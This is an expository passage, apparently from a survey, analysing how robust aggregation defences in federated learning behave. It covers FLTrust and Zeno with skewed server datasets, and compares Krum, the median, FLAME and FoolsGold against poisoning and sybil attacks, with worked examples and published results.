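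Both vectors in the product are averages over examples, so each can be split up by class. Let $g_c$ be the average gradient over examples of class $c$. (The loss on that class falls fastest in the direction $-g_c$. Using descent directions throughout would flip both signs and leave the product unchanged.) If class $c$ makes up a share $v_c$ of the server's set and $p_{ic}$ of client $i$'s data, then

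$$\nabla f_V = \sum_c v_c\, g_c, \qquad u_i = \sum_c p_{ic}\, g_c, \qquad \langle \nabla f_V, u_i\rangle = \sum_c \sum_d v_c\, p_{id}\, \langle g_c, g_d\rangle$$

This product is an honest client's score, and it depends on the client's mix of classes. A client whose classes are rare in the server's set gets a low score no matter how good its data are.

*Federated Learning with Non-IID Data* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2018) splits clients' training steps by class in the same way. The split is exact for a single step over all of a client's examples if each class has the same distribution of examples on every client. Over several local steps, the clients' parameters drift apart, and so do their gradients.

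Zhao and colleagues also measured how strongly the mix of classes affects training when every client is honest. They gave ten clients equal amounts of data and calculated each client's distance from the population as $\sum_c |p_{ic} - p_c|$, where $p_{ic}$ is the share of class $c$ in client $i$'s data and $p_c$ is its share in the whole population. With ten equally common classes, this distance is 0 for an evenly mixed client and 1.8 for a client with only one class. After one round, larger distances left the averaged model further from a centrally trained one in every layer of the network. After 500 rounds, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 81.0% at a distance of 0, 78.2% at 1.08 and 44.0% at 1.8. A server-held set that takes 60% of its examples from one class and the rest evenly from the other nine has a distance of 1.0.

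### A worked example with ten classes

Suppose that the ten class gradients all have the same length $G$ and are orthogonal, meaning at right angles to one another. Then every product of two different classes is zero, and the cosine similarity between the server's gradient and the client's is

$$\cos(\nabla f_V, u_i) = \frac{\sum_c v_c\, p_{ic}}{\sqrt{\sum_c v_c^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_c p_{ic}^2}}$$

Researchers call the share of the server's set that comes from one chosen class the bias probability. Let class 1 be the chosen class. Three kinds of honest client then get these similarities:

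| Server-held set | Evenly mixed client | Client with class 1 only | Client with class 2 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced (10% from each class) | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 60% from class 1 | 0.51 | 0.98 | 0.07 |
| 100% from class 1 | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

In the middle row, each of the other nine classes has a share of 0.4/9, or 0.044. The server's gradient has length $\sqrt{0.6^2 + 9 \times 0.044^2}\;G = 0.615\,G$, so the class-2 client's similarity is 0.044/0.615, or 0.07. FLTrust would give this client about a seventh of the evenly mixed client's weight. A harmful update would need a similarity of only 0.1 to get more weight than this client. In the last row, the class-2 client gets a trust score of 0, the same as an attacker that reverses its update.

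A skewed server dataset also changes what the model learns from the clients' combined updates. Suppose there are ten clients, each with a different class. Their similarities to the server's update are proportional to $v_c$, so their weights in FLTrust's average are $v_c$. With a bias probability of 0.6, the class-1 client gets 60% of the weight and each of the others gets 4.4%. The combined update is then parallel to the server's own. Although the clients contribute more examples than the server has, FLTrust weights their classes in the server's proportions.

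Zeno ranks these clients in the same order. The estimated fall in loss is $0.6\,\gamma G^2$ for the class-1 client and $0.044\,\gamma G^2$ for each of the others, so when the server drops the lowest-scoring clients, it starts with those whose classes are rare in its own dataset.

The guarantee for Zeno++ excludes large mismatches by assumption. It requires the validation set to be close to the training data, in the sense that $\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla f_V(x) - \nabla F(x)\|^2$ stays below a constant, where $F$ is the loss over all clients' data. *Secure Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning via Clustering* (2021) adapts the score to federated learning and makes the same assumption. In the example with 60% from class 1, and classes balanced across the clients as a whole, the squared difference is

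$$G^2\sum_c (v_c - p_c)^2 = 0.28\,G^2$$

whereas the squared length of the true gradient is only $0.1\,G^2$. The error in the server's gradient is therefore larger than the gradient it is meant to estimate.

### When class gradients conflict

Real class gradients are not orthogonal. Training on a cat image raises the network's output for "cat" and lowers its outputs for the other classes, so the gradients of different classes partly oppose one another in the last layer. At the start of training, when a ten-class model gives every class a probability of 10%, the gradients of any two classes with respect to the ten output biases (the constants added to each class's score) have a cosine of −1/9. In earlier layers, the gradients may well point in similar directions, because recognizing cats and recognizing trucks both require detecting edges.

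Even a slight conflict between class gradients matters for clients with little overlap. If every pair of class gradients has a cosine of −0.05 instead of 0, the class-2 client's similarity in the middle row falls from 0.07 to just below 0, and FLTrust gives its update no weight. If every pair has a cosine of 0.2, the client's similarity rises to 0.33. The table therefore indicates the direction of the effect, but the actual numbers depend on the network, the task and the stage of training.

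Hsieh, Phanishayee and colleagues (2019), in *The Non-IID Data Quagmire of Decentralized Machine Learning*, describe training on data that differ between clients as a "tug-of-war" in which each part of the data pulls the model towards itself. They divided CIFAR-10 into five parts with two classes each and trained four kinds of network with three algorithms, including federated averaging. Accuracy fell by between 3% and 74%, although no client was malicious. Exchanging updates after every training step solved the problem for some networks but not for all.

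### Differences beyond the mix of classes

The mix of classes can be very uneven in practice. Hsieh and colleagues collected 736,005 photographs of 41 kinds of mammal from Flickr and sorted them by continent. After they adjusted for the number of pictures from each continent, Africa had 72% of the zebra pictures and Oceania had 92% of the kangaroo pictures. No animal was among the five most concentrated on more than one continent. A company that built its validation set from European photographs would have many hedgehogs but very few kangaroos, so its scores would barely reflect how well Australian clients' models recognize kangaroos.

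Clients can also have the same classes but different inputs. *A survey on Clustered Federated Learning* (2025) gives the example of two clients with the same digits, one written in thick strokes and the other in thin ones. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* mentions that photographs of parked cars show snow in winter only in some parts of the United States. In the formula, each client then has its own class gradients, and balancing the server's set by class doesn't make the server's gradients match them. If each of a client's class gradients has a cosine of 0.5 with the server's gradient for that class, and gradients for different classes remain orthogonal, the client's similarities in the table are halved. A validation set of adults' X-rays could contain every diagnosis in the right proportion and still lead the server to score the children's hospital too low.

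Differences in what the labels mean are harder to deal with. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* notes that labels for sentiment vary between people and regions. A reviewer who calls a film "sick" may be praising it or complaining about it. If a simple model gives a review with features $z$ a probability $\sigma$ of being positive, the gradient of its loss is $(\sigma - 1)\,z$ for the label "positive" and $\sigma z$ for "negative". These gradients point in opposite directions. If the server labels the review as negative, a client that labels it as positive gets a similarity of −1 on that example, the same as an attacker who flips the label. If the server includes the review twice, once with each label, the gradients cancel at $\sigma = 0.5$, leaving no direction to compare with the client's gradient.

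No single validation set is right for all clients in this case, because the correct label for the same input can differ between clients. *FedRC* (2023) points out that a single model can't work for all of them either, since the boundary between the classes differs between clients. The alternative is to train a separate model for each client or for each group of clients that agree on the labels. The server would then need a validation set for each group, and it would have to know a client's group before judging its update. An attacker that relabels every 7 as a 1 could pass for a group with its own labeling conventions.

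Clients also hold different amounts of data. Nguyen and colleagues note that people contributed widely varying amounts to FEMNIST, a collection of about 800,000 handwritten characters sorted by writer. A client with few examples sends a noisier update, which lowers its cosine similarity to the server's gradient. Suppose the noise in a single example's gradient is ten times as long as the true gradient and at right angles to the server's gradient. Averaging over 100 examples leaves noise as long as the true gradient, which multiplies the client's similarity by 0.71. With 10,000 examples, the factor is 0.995. An honest client with little data therefore looks less trustworthy than one with more data of the same kind.

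When clients hold different amounts of data, it is also unclear what a representative dataset should represent. If one hospital has 90% of the X-rays, a random sample of all X-rays will come mostly from that hospital's patients. Sampling equally from each hospital would make the scores fairer to small hospitals, but the sample would no longer match the pooled data that federated averaging trains on.

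A fixed validation set that represents the participating clients in one round may also fail to represent them in another. Phones usually meet the conditions for training at night, so the time of day determines which regions take part. A round at 3 a.m. in Sydney will include many Australian phones. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* adds that the devices that train a model can differ from those that will use it, for example because training requires more memory. The server then has to choose which population its examples should resemble.

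### A fair dataset can still penalize specialists

Correcting the skew of the server's set would solve only part of the problem. In the first row of the table, the set is perfectly balanced, yet a client with one class scores a third as high as a client with an even mix. This does harm when a few single-class clients work alongside many with mixed data, but not when every client has a single class and all the classes are equally common, because the clients then get equal weights.

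Suppose nine clients each hold the first nine classes in equal shares, and a tenth client of the same size holds only class 10. If the root dataset is balanced and the class gradients are orthogonal and equally long, each of the first nine clients has a cosine similarity of 0.95 to the server's update, and the tenth has 0.32. FLTrust also rescales all updates to the same length. The average of nine orthogonal gradients is a third as long as each of them, so rescaling stretches the first nine clients' updates three times as much as the tenth's. Together, the similarity weights and the rescaling make the combined update push one ninth as hard towards learning class 10 as towards any other class, whereas a plain average would push equally towards all ten. Zeno estimates the same fall in loss for every client, but the tenth client's gradient is three times as long as the others', so its penalty,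 which depends on squared length, is nine times as large.

In *Is Shapley Value fair?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2021) study Mavericks, which are clients that alone hold most of the data for a class. They measure each client's contribution by its Shapley value, a standard way to divide credit among contributors. This is the client's average effect on the model's loss when it joins each possible subset of the other clients. Huang and colleagues conclude that Mavericks score below average early in training and about average later, even though they hold more data than other clients. A skewed test set can't explain this result, because they assume that the test data closely match the clients' data as a whole. Their derivation relies on several approximations. In their simulations on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, a single Maverick scored below average early on, but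 two or three Mavericks scored close to average.

A low score can be a reasonable estimate of what an update would do by itself in one round. A model that has just trained only on T-shirts will tend to label everything a T-shirt, which raises the loss on the other nine classes. Huang and colleagues also found that including a Maverick in every round hurt accuracy in the long run. But a low score can still be a bad reason to exclude the client, since the model can't learn the class from anyone else. *Assessing the Impacts of Imperfect Datasets on Client Selections in Federated Learning* (Tsai, Yen and Chen, 2026) similarly notes that leaving out clients with noisy or non-IID data may help, but a heavily biased selection may itself make learning worse.

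In *Secure and Fault Tolerant Decentralized Learning*, Prakash, Hashemi and colleagues (2020) tested FLTrust with a root dataset that should have been close to ideal, a random 1% of the training data. They sorted the images by class and divided them among 23 clients, some of them faulty, so that with CIFAR-10 each client had only one or two classes. FLTrust was more accurate than earlier defences but fell well short of the accuracy reached when the faulty clients are known. Prakash and colleagues attribute this to information lost when the server compares one-sided client updates with a root update from a quite different mix of classes. If the gradients of different classes were orthogonal, this split should have done little harm, because all the clients would have scored about the same. Noise in the root update and conflicts between class gradients probably account for much of the shortfall.

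One possible repair is to score each class separately. Yang, Jarin and colleagues (2024), in *Maverick-Aware Shapley Valuation for Client Selection in Federated Learning*, compute a Shapley value for each client and class, then add these values up with weights that favour the classes the model still gets wrong:

$$\beta^c = \frac{\exp\big((1-a_c)/T\big)}{\sum_d \exp\big((1-a_d)/T\big)}$$

Here $a_c$ is the model's accuracy on class $c$, measured on the server's validation set, and $T$ controls how strongly the weights favour difficult classes. With $T = 0.2$, if accuracy is 0.9 on nine classes and 0.1 on the tenth, the tenth class gets a weight of 0.86.

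In tests on MNIST with 50 clients, two of them Mavericks, this method gave the Mavericks more credit than any of the six methods Yang and colleagues compared it with did. The model was also more accurate with the Mavericks than without them, whereas under plain federated averaging their presence made little difference. But the server needs examples of every class, including the rare ones, to compute $a_c$. Giving more credit to clients that seem to hold a rare class also creates an incentive to fake one. Yang and colleagues warn that attackers could pose as Mavericks, but leave this problem to future work.

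### Why the server can't simply collect a better set

The server can't correct a skewed dataset by matching it to the clients' class shares, because those shares are private. A hospital, for instance, may be unable to disclose its share of HIV diagnoses. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *FL-OA*, name privacy and regulation as the reasons a root dataset is hard to build in practice. Using an outside auditor doesn't remove the mismatch, because, as they note, the auditor's data will also differ from the clients'.

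Even if clients are willing to report their class shares, the server can't check the reports. Huang and colleagues' method for selecting clients depends on such reports and assumes that everyone is honest. Suppose that 80 of 100 clients truthfully report ten equal classes, and 20 malicious ones claim to have only class 1. The average report then puts class 1 at 28%. If the server builds its dataset to match, the malicious clients will have shifted its standard in favour of updates that resemble class 1 before sending any updates themselves. In the orthogonal example, a client with only class 1 would get a similarity of 0.76, and a client with only class 2 would get 0.22.

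The server could instead ask clients for examples. Xie and colleagues suggest that a group of trusted clients could upload some of their data with noise added for privacy, or that a trusted third party could supply the set. Both options require the server to know whom to trust, and trusted clients may not have the same kind of data as the rest. Prakash and colleagues ask every client for a small sample, so the server can compare each client's update with that client's own data. They assume the samples are clean because clients in their setting may malfunction but don't lie. A malicious client that flips its labels could also flip them in its sample, and its update would then match the sample.

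Sending data from the server to the clients would make the clients more alike. Zhao and colleagues gave every client the same small dataset, spread evenly over the classes, to add to its own training data. When the shared data amounted to 5%, accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by about 30%. But the server must already have a suitable dataset to send, and malicious clients can ignore it.

Even a server that could sample the pooled data at random could miss rare classes. If a class makes up 1% of the data, the probability that 100 random examples include none from that class is $0.99^{100}$, or 37%. The server would need about 300 examples to have a 95% chance of including at least one. CIFAR-100 has a hundred equally common classes, so a random root dataset of 100 images would lack 37 of them on average. In the orthogonal example, a client whose data all come from a missing class gets a trust score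 of 0.

A server that knows the classes in advance can avoid this by collecting a fixed number of examples of each, which is easy when it already owns suitable data. In *Federated Art Chase* (2026), the provider trains a model on its own clean images before the clients fine-tune it, so it can keep 100 images from each of ten classes as a root dataset. But the provider still can't tell whether its images resemble the clients' images, and balancing the classes doesn't stop FLTrust from lowering the trust score of a client that has only one class.

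## How much mismatch the server's dataset can tolerate

The operator of a deployed server can't tell how well its dataset matches the clients' data, but a researcher who builds both datasets can skew the server's step by step until the defence fails.

### Skewing the set towards one class

In the oldest and still most detailed of these tests, Cao and colleagues raised the bias probability of FLTrust's default 100-example root dataset as high as 1.0. The bias probability is the share of examples drawn from class 1, and they drew the rest at random from the other classes. A fifth of the clients were malicious.

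Besides MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, the researchers used two smaller datasets. CH-MNIST has 5,000 images of tissue from colorectal cancer patients, in eight classes. The other has activity data from the phones of 30 people, and the model has to distinguish six activities, such as walking and sitting. Each person is one client, so this is the only task for which the researchers didn't divide the data themselves.

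In each cell below, the first number is the error rate without an attack and the second is the error rate under the attack tailored to FLTrust:

| Task | Balanced | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, IID | 0.04 / 0.04 | 0.04 / 0.05 | 0.04 / 0.08 | 0.05 / 0.12 | 0.05 / 0.90 | 0.34 / 0.90 |
| MNIST, $q = 0.5$ | 0.05 / 0.06 | 0.05 / 0.07 | 0.06 / 0.08 | 0.08 / 0.13 | 0.11 / 0.90 | 0.80 / 0.90 |
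| Fashion-MNIST | 0.11 / 0.14 | 0.11 / 0.14 | 0.12 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.90 | 0.16 / 0.90 | 0.90 / 0.90 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.18 / 0.20 | 0.18 / 0.20 | 0.18 / 0.27 | 0.21 / 0.68 | 0.90 / 0.90 | 0.90 / 0.90 |
| Phone activity | 0.04 / 0.05 | 0.04 / 0.05 | 0.06 / 0.06 | 0.06 / 0.09 | 0.07 / 0.48 | 0.48 / 0.48 |
| CH-MNIST | 0.10 / 0.13 | 0.10 / 0.14 | 0.11 / 0.14 | 0.13 / 0.89 | 0.13 / 0.89 | 0.89 / 0.89 |

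On CIFAR-10 without an attack, the error rate stays at 0.18 up to a bias probability of 0.4, rises to 0.21 at 0.6 and jumps to 0.90 at 0.8, which is no better than guessing. Under the tailored attack, it reaches 0.27 at 0.4 and 0.68 at 0.6. On MNIST and the activity data, the error rates under attack are at most 0.13 at 0.6, but at 0.8 the attack succeeds there too.

A skewed root dataset may do little harm until someone attacks. On Fashion-MNIST, a bias probability of 0.6 raises the error rate from 0.11 to only 0.15 when all clients are honest. At the same bias, the tailored attack raises it to 0.90. Good accuracy in a trial run with trusted clients is therefore weak evidence that the root dataset is good enough.

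The tailored attack also isn't always the most damaging. On MNIST with IID data and a bias probability of 0.6, it raised the error rate only to 0.12, while the attack designed for Krum raised it to 0.89. Since the tailored attack comes from an approximate search, its results are a lower bound on the damage a capable attacker could do.

### Why the failure is sudden

If class gradients are orthogonal, FLTrust should get worse gradually as the bias probability rises. With ten classes and $q = 0.5$, the 10% of clients that hold mostly class 1 would get 23% of the total weight at a bias probability of 0.4, 32% at 0.6 and 41% at 0.8. Those clients also hold other classes, so even at 0.8 class 1 would make up only 24% of the combined update, and every other class about 8.5%. This fits the mild decline on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST without an attack, but not the collapse on CIFAR-10.

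One likely cause is the small size of the root dataset. A bias probability of 0.8 leaves 20 examples for the other nine classes, or about two each. At least one class will be missing from 64% of such sets, compared with 8% at a bias probability of 0.6. The test therefore combines a surplus of one class with a severe shortage of the others. A root dataset of 5,000 images with the same bias would contain about 111 images of each of the other classes and might do much better. Cao and colleagues varied the size from 50 to 500, but only for representative samples of MNIST, where 100 examples were enough and more helped only slightly.

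At a bias probability of 1.0, the rescaling step probably causes the failure. A model that labels every image as class 1 has almost no loss on a root dataset that contains only class 1, so the server's own update shrinks to almost nothing. FLTrust rescales every client's update to the length of the server's update, so training stops. The MNIST results fit this explanation. The test set has 1,135 ones among its 10,000 images, so a model that always answers "1" has an error rate of 0.89. Cao and colleagues report this rate at a bias probability of 1.0 under the attacks tailored to Krum and the trimmed mean.

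Theory gives a rough idea of how much mismatch should start to cause problems. *On Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms for Byzantine-Robust Optimization* (Shestakov, Aletov and Beznosikov, 2026) studies a method that, like FLTrust, weights clients by their agreement with a trusted gradient. Let $f_0$ be the loss on the server's data and $f$ the average loss over the honest clients. The paper assumes that $\|\nabla f_0 - \nabla f\|^2 \le \eta_0 + \eta_1\,\|\nabla f\|^2$ always holds, with $\eta_1 < 1$.

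The constant $\eta_1$ limits the error in the server's gradient relative to the true gradient. The constant $\eta_0$ covers the error that remains at the clients' best model, where $\nabla f$ is zero but the gradient on a skewed dataset usually isn't. When clients send their gradients uncompressed, the bound on the average of $\|\nabla f\|^2$ over training contains the term $2\eta_0/(1-\eta_1)$. More training doesn't reduce this term, which grows without limit as $\eta_1$ approaches 1.

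In the example with ten orthogonal class gradients, a bias probability of $b$ gives a squared error of $11.1\,(b - 0.1)^2$ times the squared length of the true gradient. This multiple is 0.11 at $b = 0.2$, 1.00 at 0.4 and 2.78 at 0.6. With $\eta_0 = 0$, the assumption therefore fails from 0.4 upwards, which is about where FLTrust's error rate starts to rise under attack. The agreement is partly luck, because the two methods differ and real class gradients aren't orthogonal. The assumption is also stricter than necessary, since a method can work even when the assumption fails, as FLTrust did on MNIST at 0.6.

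### Missing classes and corrupted examples

The effect of missing classes depends on how data are distributed among the clients. At a bias probability of 1.0, the root dataset for MNIST contains only ones and lacks the other nine digits. Without an attack, FLTrust had an error rate of only 0.34 when the clients' data were IID, but 0.80 with $q = 0.5$. With IID data, every client trains on all ten digits, so the global model learns the other nine from their updates. When clients specialize, the same root dataset biases FLTrust towards those with many ones. On Purchase-100, which sorts customers' purchase records into 100 classes, Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026) found in *XFED* that FLTrust's accuracy without an attack fell from 73.9% at a bias probability of 0.1 to 60.2% at 0.9. At 0.9, a root dataset of 100 examples can cover at most 11 classes.

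Xiao and colleagues tested missing classes more directly with BR-DRAG, which pulls each client's update towards the server's instead of dropping it. The clients' data were strongly non-IID, with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1, and the malicious clients multiplied their updates by random numbers. Xiao and colleagues changed the root dataset in three ways:

- They varied its size from 2,000 to 6,000 examples, and accuracy fell as the set got smaller.
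- They corrupted up to 10% of a set of 3,000 examples, which also lowered accuracy. With 5% corrupted, BR-DRAG was about as accurate as FLTrust with a clean set.
- They removed every example of classes 1, 2 and 3 while leaving the clients' data unchanged. Accuracy fell again, but BR-DRAG still did better than FLTrust with all the classes.

It is hard to tell how severe the third test was, because Xiao and colleagues name CIFAR-100 in their text but CIFAR-10 in the caption to the results. The three missing classes are 30% of CIFAR-10 but only 3% of CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-100, even a model that never recognized any of the three would lose at most three percentage points of overall accuracy.

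BR-DRAG was less accurate when the three classes were missing, which is better evidence of how well it tolerates missing classes than its lead over FLTrust. That lead is plausible, because in the orthogonal example FLTrust gives no weight to a client whose data all come from a missing class, whereas BR-DRAG keeps half of that client's update. But the lead only shows how BR-DRAG compares with another method, and Xiao and colleagues describe FLTrust with a formula that differs from the published one.

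The corruption test matters because a root dataset may not be as clean as its owner thinks. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that FLTrust may fail if an insider poisons the root dataset or the server collects poisoned examples from the internet.

### A small balanced set for choosing clients

The most optimistic result comes from *VARS-FL* (Lakas and Ferrag, 2026), which studies industrial networks. It uses a validation set to choose which clients should train, not to catch attackers, and all its clients are honest. The server measures how much each client's model lowers the validation loss, averages the client's last five scores and multiplies the average by a factor that grows slowly with the number of rounds the client has joined. The server selects clients at random for the first 15 rounds. After that, it fills seven of the ten places in each round with the highest-scoring clients and the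 other three at random.

They tested this on Edge-IIoTset, a collection of network traffic with one normal class and 14 kinds of attack on the network. The 100 clients held between one and 15 classes each. Lakas and Ferrag first used a validation set of 110,407 examples in natural proportions, then one of 2,250 examples with 150 from each class. The averages over three runs were:

| Measure | Random selection | VARS-FL, 110,407 examples | VARS-FL, 2,250 examples |
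|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.767 | 0.819 | 0.816 |
| F1, averaged over classes | 0.557 | 0.642 | 0.637 |
| Precision | 0.728 | 0.803 | 0.739 |
| Loss | 0.585 | 0.494 | 0.489 |

The small set preserved almost all of the gain in accuracy and F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's predictions for a class that are correct) with recall (the share of the class's examples that the model finds). Lakas and Ferrag state that every measure changed by less than one percentage point, but precision fell by 6.4 points, losing most of its gain over random selection. This drop could be chance, since precision had a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points between runs.

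They explain the result by arguing that the score is a difference between two losses on the same set, so any bias in the set largely cancels out. This argument is wrong in general, because subtracting the losses doesn't remove the weights that the set gives to the classes. Suppose client A lowers the loss on class 1 by 0.2 and client B lowers the loss on class 2 by 0.3, and neither changes the loss on the other class. On a validation set with equal shares of the two classes, A scores 0.10 and B scores 0.15. If 80% of the set comes from class 1, A scores 0.16 and B scores 0.06.

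A better explanation is that the small set's skew was harmless. The rarest attack made up about 0.1% of the examples in natural proportions and 6.7% after balancing. It also set the limit of 150 examples per class, so the small set had about as many examples of it as the large one. The test therefore removed surplus examples of common classes without creating a shortage of any class. Lakas and Ferrag warn that the set must cover all classes, because the score may undervalue clients that hold a class missing from the server's set.

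Even when the server's dataset has good coverage, the server can undervalue some useful clients. In one run with the large set, VARS-FL raised recall for port scanning from 0.41 to 0.93 compared with random selection, but lowered it for another kind of intrusion from 0.90 to 0.79. Lakas and Ferrag attribute the drop to clients whose data the model already classified well. These clients' updates barely reduced the validation loss, so the server chose them less often.

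### Server data from another source

Cao and colleagues drew the root dataset from the same pool as the clients' data, and Lakas and Ferrag took both validation sets from the same benchmark as the clients' data. The server's few examples of each class are therefore representative of the clients' data, and only the class proportions are wrong. In practice, the images are likely to differ too, as adults' X-rays differ from children's. A bias probability of 0.1 doesn't rule out this kind of mismatch.

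The main exception is the work on server learning by Mai and colleagues. For EMNIST, their server had computer-font characters, with 20 images per class that varied only in size and angle. Many EMNIST classes contain both capital and small letters, but the server had only one of the two. For CIFAR-10, it had photographs from another collection, with none for the frog class.

With a Dirichlet parameter of 0.3, which makes the clients' data somewhat less skewed than in the results given earlier, the accuracies in percent were:

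| Use of the server's data | CIFAR-10, no malicious clients | 30% malicious | 60% malicious | EMNIST, no malicious clients | 30% malicious | 60% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.8 | 66.1 | 9.0 | 85.8 | 83.0 | 4.1 |
| Filter and training, $\gamma = 0.05$ | 71.6 | 70.3 | 53.6 | 84.9 | 84.7 | 20.7 |
| Filter and training, $\gamma = 0.2$ | 70.9 | 68.0 | 42.7 | 84.6 | 84.5 | 79.9 |
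| Filter and training, $\gamma = 2$ | 68.0 | 64.6 | 39.8 | 84.5 | 84.3 | 78.8 |

All four rows use either the loss-based filter or no filter, and combine updates by their geometric median. The server's data didn't help when every client was honest, which Mai and colleagues attribute partly to how much those data differed from the clients'. With 30% of clients malicious, the best setting added 4.2 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 1.7 on EMNIST. With 60% malicious, the model was usable only with the server's data.

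So poor data can be worth having, but the server has to decide how much to rely on them. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell steadily as $\gamma$, the weight of the server's own training, rose from 0.05 to 2. On EMNIST with 60% malicious clients, a weight of 0.05 was far too low. A deployed server couldn't tune $\gamma$ this way without a representative test set, though values between 0.1 and 1 gave large gains on both tasks when most clients were malicious. Accuracy also depends on the filter. With $\gamma = 1$ and 30% malicious clients on EMNIST, it was 35.6% with the filter that drops updates by their angle to the server's gradient and 84.4% with the loss-based filter.

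Mai and colleagues, citing their earlier work, state that the server's data can help if they differ less from the clients' pooled data than the clients' datasets differ from one another. By this standard, an imperfect server dataset is most useful when clients are very diverse, which is also when a good one is hardest to collect. *FoggyTrust* reduces the mismatch by computing trust scores at intermediate servers, each responsible for a group of clients with similar data, so no single reference dataset has to suit every client. Its tests include a real set of safari images, intended to represent wildlife monitoring at many sites.

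The results on server learning don't show that a missing class is safe. Mai and colleagues report only overall accuracy, and a model that never recognized a frog would lose at most ten percentage points on CIFAR-10. Their malicious clients also reversed whole updates or shifted every label, which reduces accuracy on classes that the server can check. An attacker who knew that the server had no frog images could train normally on the other nine classes and mislabel only the frogs, and the server would have no examples that directly showed the damage.

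## Comparing clients' updates with one another

A server with no validation data can still compare the updates that clients send in a round. If most clients are honest and hold similar data, their updates are close together and a harmful one will probably be farther away. The server must be able to see individual updates to make this comparison. Because these methods judge each client's update against the others, most of them assume that the majority of clients are honest.

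### Krum, the median and the trimmed mean

The oldest of these methods change how the server combines updates, so that outliers have little influence. Let $u_1, \dots, u_n$ be the updates and $b$ the largest number of malicious clients that the server allows for. Krum, the rule of Blanchard and colleagues, gives each client the score

$$\text{score}(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \|u_i - u_j\|^2$$

where $N_i$ contains the $n-b-2$ other updates closest to $u_i$. The server uses the update with the lowest score and discards all the others.

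The coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean treat each parameter separately. If $u_{(1),k} \le \dots \le u_{(n),k}$ are the clients' values for parameter $k$ in ascending order and $n$ is odd, then

$$\text{median}_k = u_{((n+1)/2),\,k}, \qquad \text{trimmed mean}_k = \frac{1}{n-2b}\sum_{i=b+1}^{n-b} u_{(i),\,k}$$

Suppose five honest clients send 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.6 for a single parameter, and two malicious ones send 9 and 10. The honest average is 1.06, but the plain average of all seven is 3.47. With $b = 2$, Krum compares each value with its three nearest neighbours and returns 0.9, which has the smallest sum of squared distances, 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.09. The median is 1.1 and the trimmed mean is 1.23.

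Krum and the trimmed mean need an honest majority. Krum's condition is stricter, $n > 2b + 2$, and the trimmed mean also requires $b$ to be at least the true number of malicious clients. The median doesn't need $b$, but it is guaranteed to lie within the range of the honest values only if most clients are honest. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023) prove in *Robust Distributed Learning* that when clients' data differ, the share of malicious clients any method can withstand may fall below one half.

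Of the three methods, only Krum scores each client. The median and the trimmed mean can protect the model, but they don't identify which clients to exclude or whose records need attention.

### Keeping the largest cluster

Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues (2021), in *FLAME*, look for a large group of similar clients. Their defence against backdoors has four steps in each round:

1. For every pair of clients, the server computes the cosine distance between their models, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity.
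2. It runs HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that finds dense regions and treats isolated points as outliers. A cluster must contain at least $n/2 + 1$ clients, so at most one can form. The server drops everyone outside it.
3. It computes the median length of all the updates, including those it has just dropped, and shortens any longer update in the cluster to this length.
4. It averages the remaining updates and adds random noise in proportion to the median length, to remove what is left of any backdoor.

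Earlier defences split the clients into two clusters and dropped the smaller one. Like the two-means clustering of losses, this discards honest clients when nobody is attacking, and it lets a few decoys with extreme updates push other malicious clients into the cluster that the server keeps. FLAME's rule treats the decoys as outliers, and their presence doesn't affect which other clients it treats as outliers.

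FLAME needs an honest majority. When tested with different shares of malicious clients, it failed once they exceeded half. The clustering step can fail even when malicious clients are a minority. In one test on network traffic, 80 of 200 clients were malicious, and each poisoned a different share of its data, between 5% and 20%. The less poisoned models filled the gap between the honest models and the most heavily poisoned ones. The reported rates imply that the filter kept all 80 malicious clients and only about 40 of the 120 honest ones. With the filter alone, the backdoor worked every time. Shortening the updates and adding noise reduced its success rate to zero, even though the server had misclassified most of the clients.

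### Distrusting updates that are too alike

Honest clients may have quite different data, whereas fake clients controlled by one attacker share a goal. Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018), in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, therefore treat close similarity as a warning sign. (A sybil is one of several false identities that belong to the same attacker.)

In an experiment on MNIST, an attacker needs only two sybils to make the model misclassify most ones as sevens. Ten honest clients each hold images of a different digit, and each sybil holds ones labelled as sevens. With one sybil, the model classifies 35.9% of ones as sevens. With two, the rate rises to 96.2%, because the sybils outnumber the only honest client that has ones.

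Their defence, FoolsGold, works as follows:

1. The server adds up each client's updates over all rounds so far. This reduces the noise from the random batches of examples in any single round.
2. It computes the cosine similarity between every pair of totals, with more weight on the parameters that matter most to the model's output.
3. It "pardons" honest clients that happen to resemble a sybil. If client $j$'s highest similarity to anyone, $v_j$, exceeds client $i$'s, the server multiplies the similarity it counts against client $i$ by $v_i/v_j$.
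4. It gives each client a weight of 1 minus its highest remaining similarity, rescales the weights so that the largest is 1, and pushes them towards 0 or 1.

Suppose two sybils have a similarity of 0.98 to each other, and an honest client has a similarity of 0.50 to one of them. Pardoning lowers the honest client's similarity to $0.50 \times 0.50/0.98 = 0.26$, which gives the client a weight of 0.74. Each sybil gets 0.02. Rescaling raises the honest client's weight to 1 and each sybil's to 0.03, and the final step reduces the sybils' weights to 0.

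FoolsGold needs neither an honest majority nor a limit on the number of attackers. A thousand sybils that send the same update all get a low weight. Fung and colleagues do assume that at least one honest client has data for each class. *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) points out that the rescaling also assumes at least one client is honest, since some client always gets full weight. It also notes that the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of clients, and that the server must store every client's history.

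If an attacker uses a single client, that client's updates look unique, so FoolsGold has no basis for reducing its weight. Colluding clients can also make their updates less alike on purpose.

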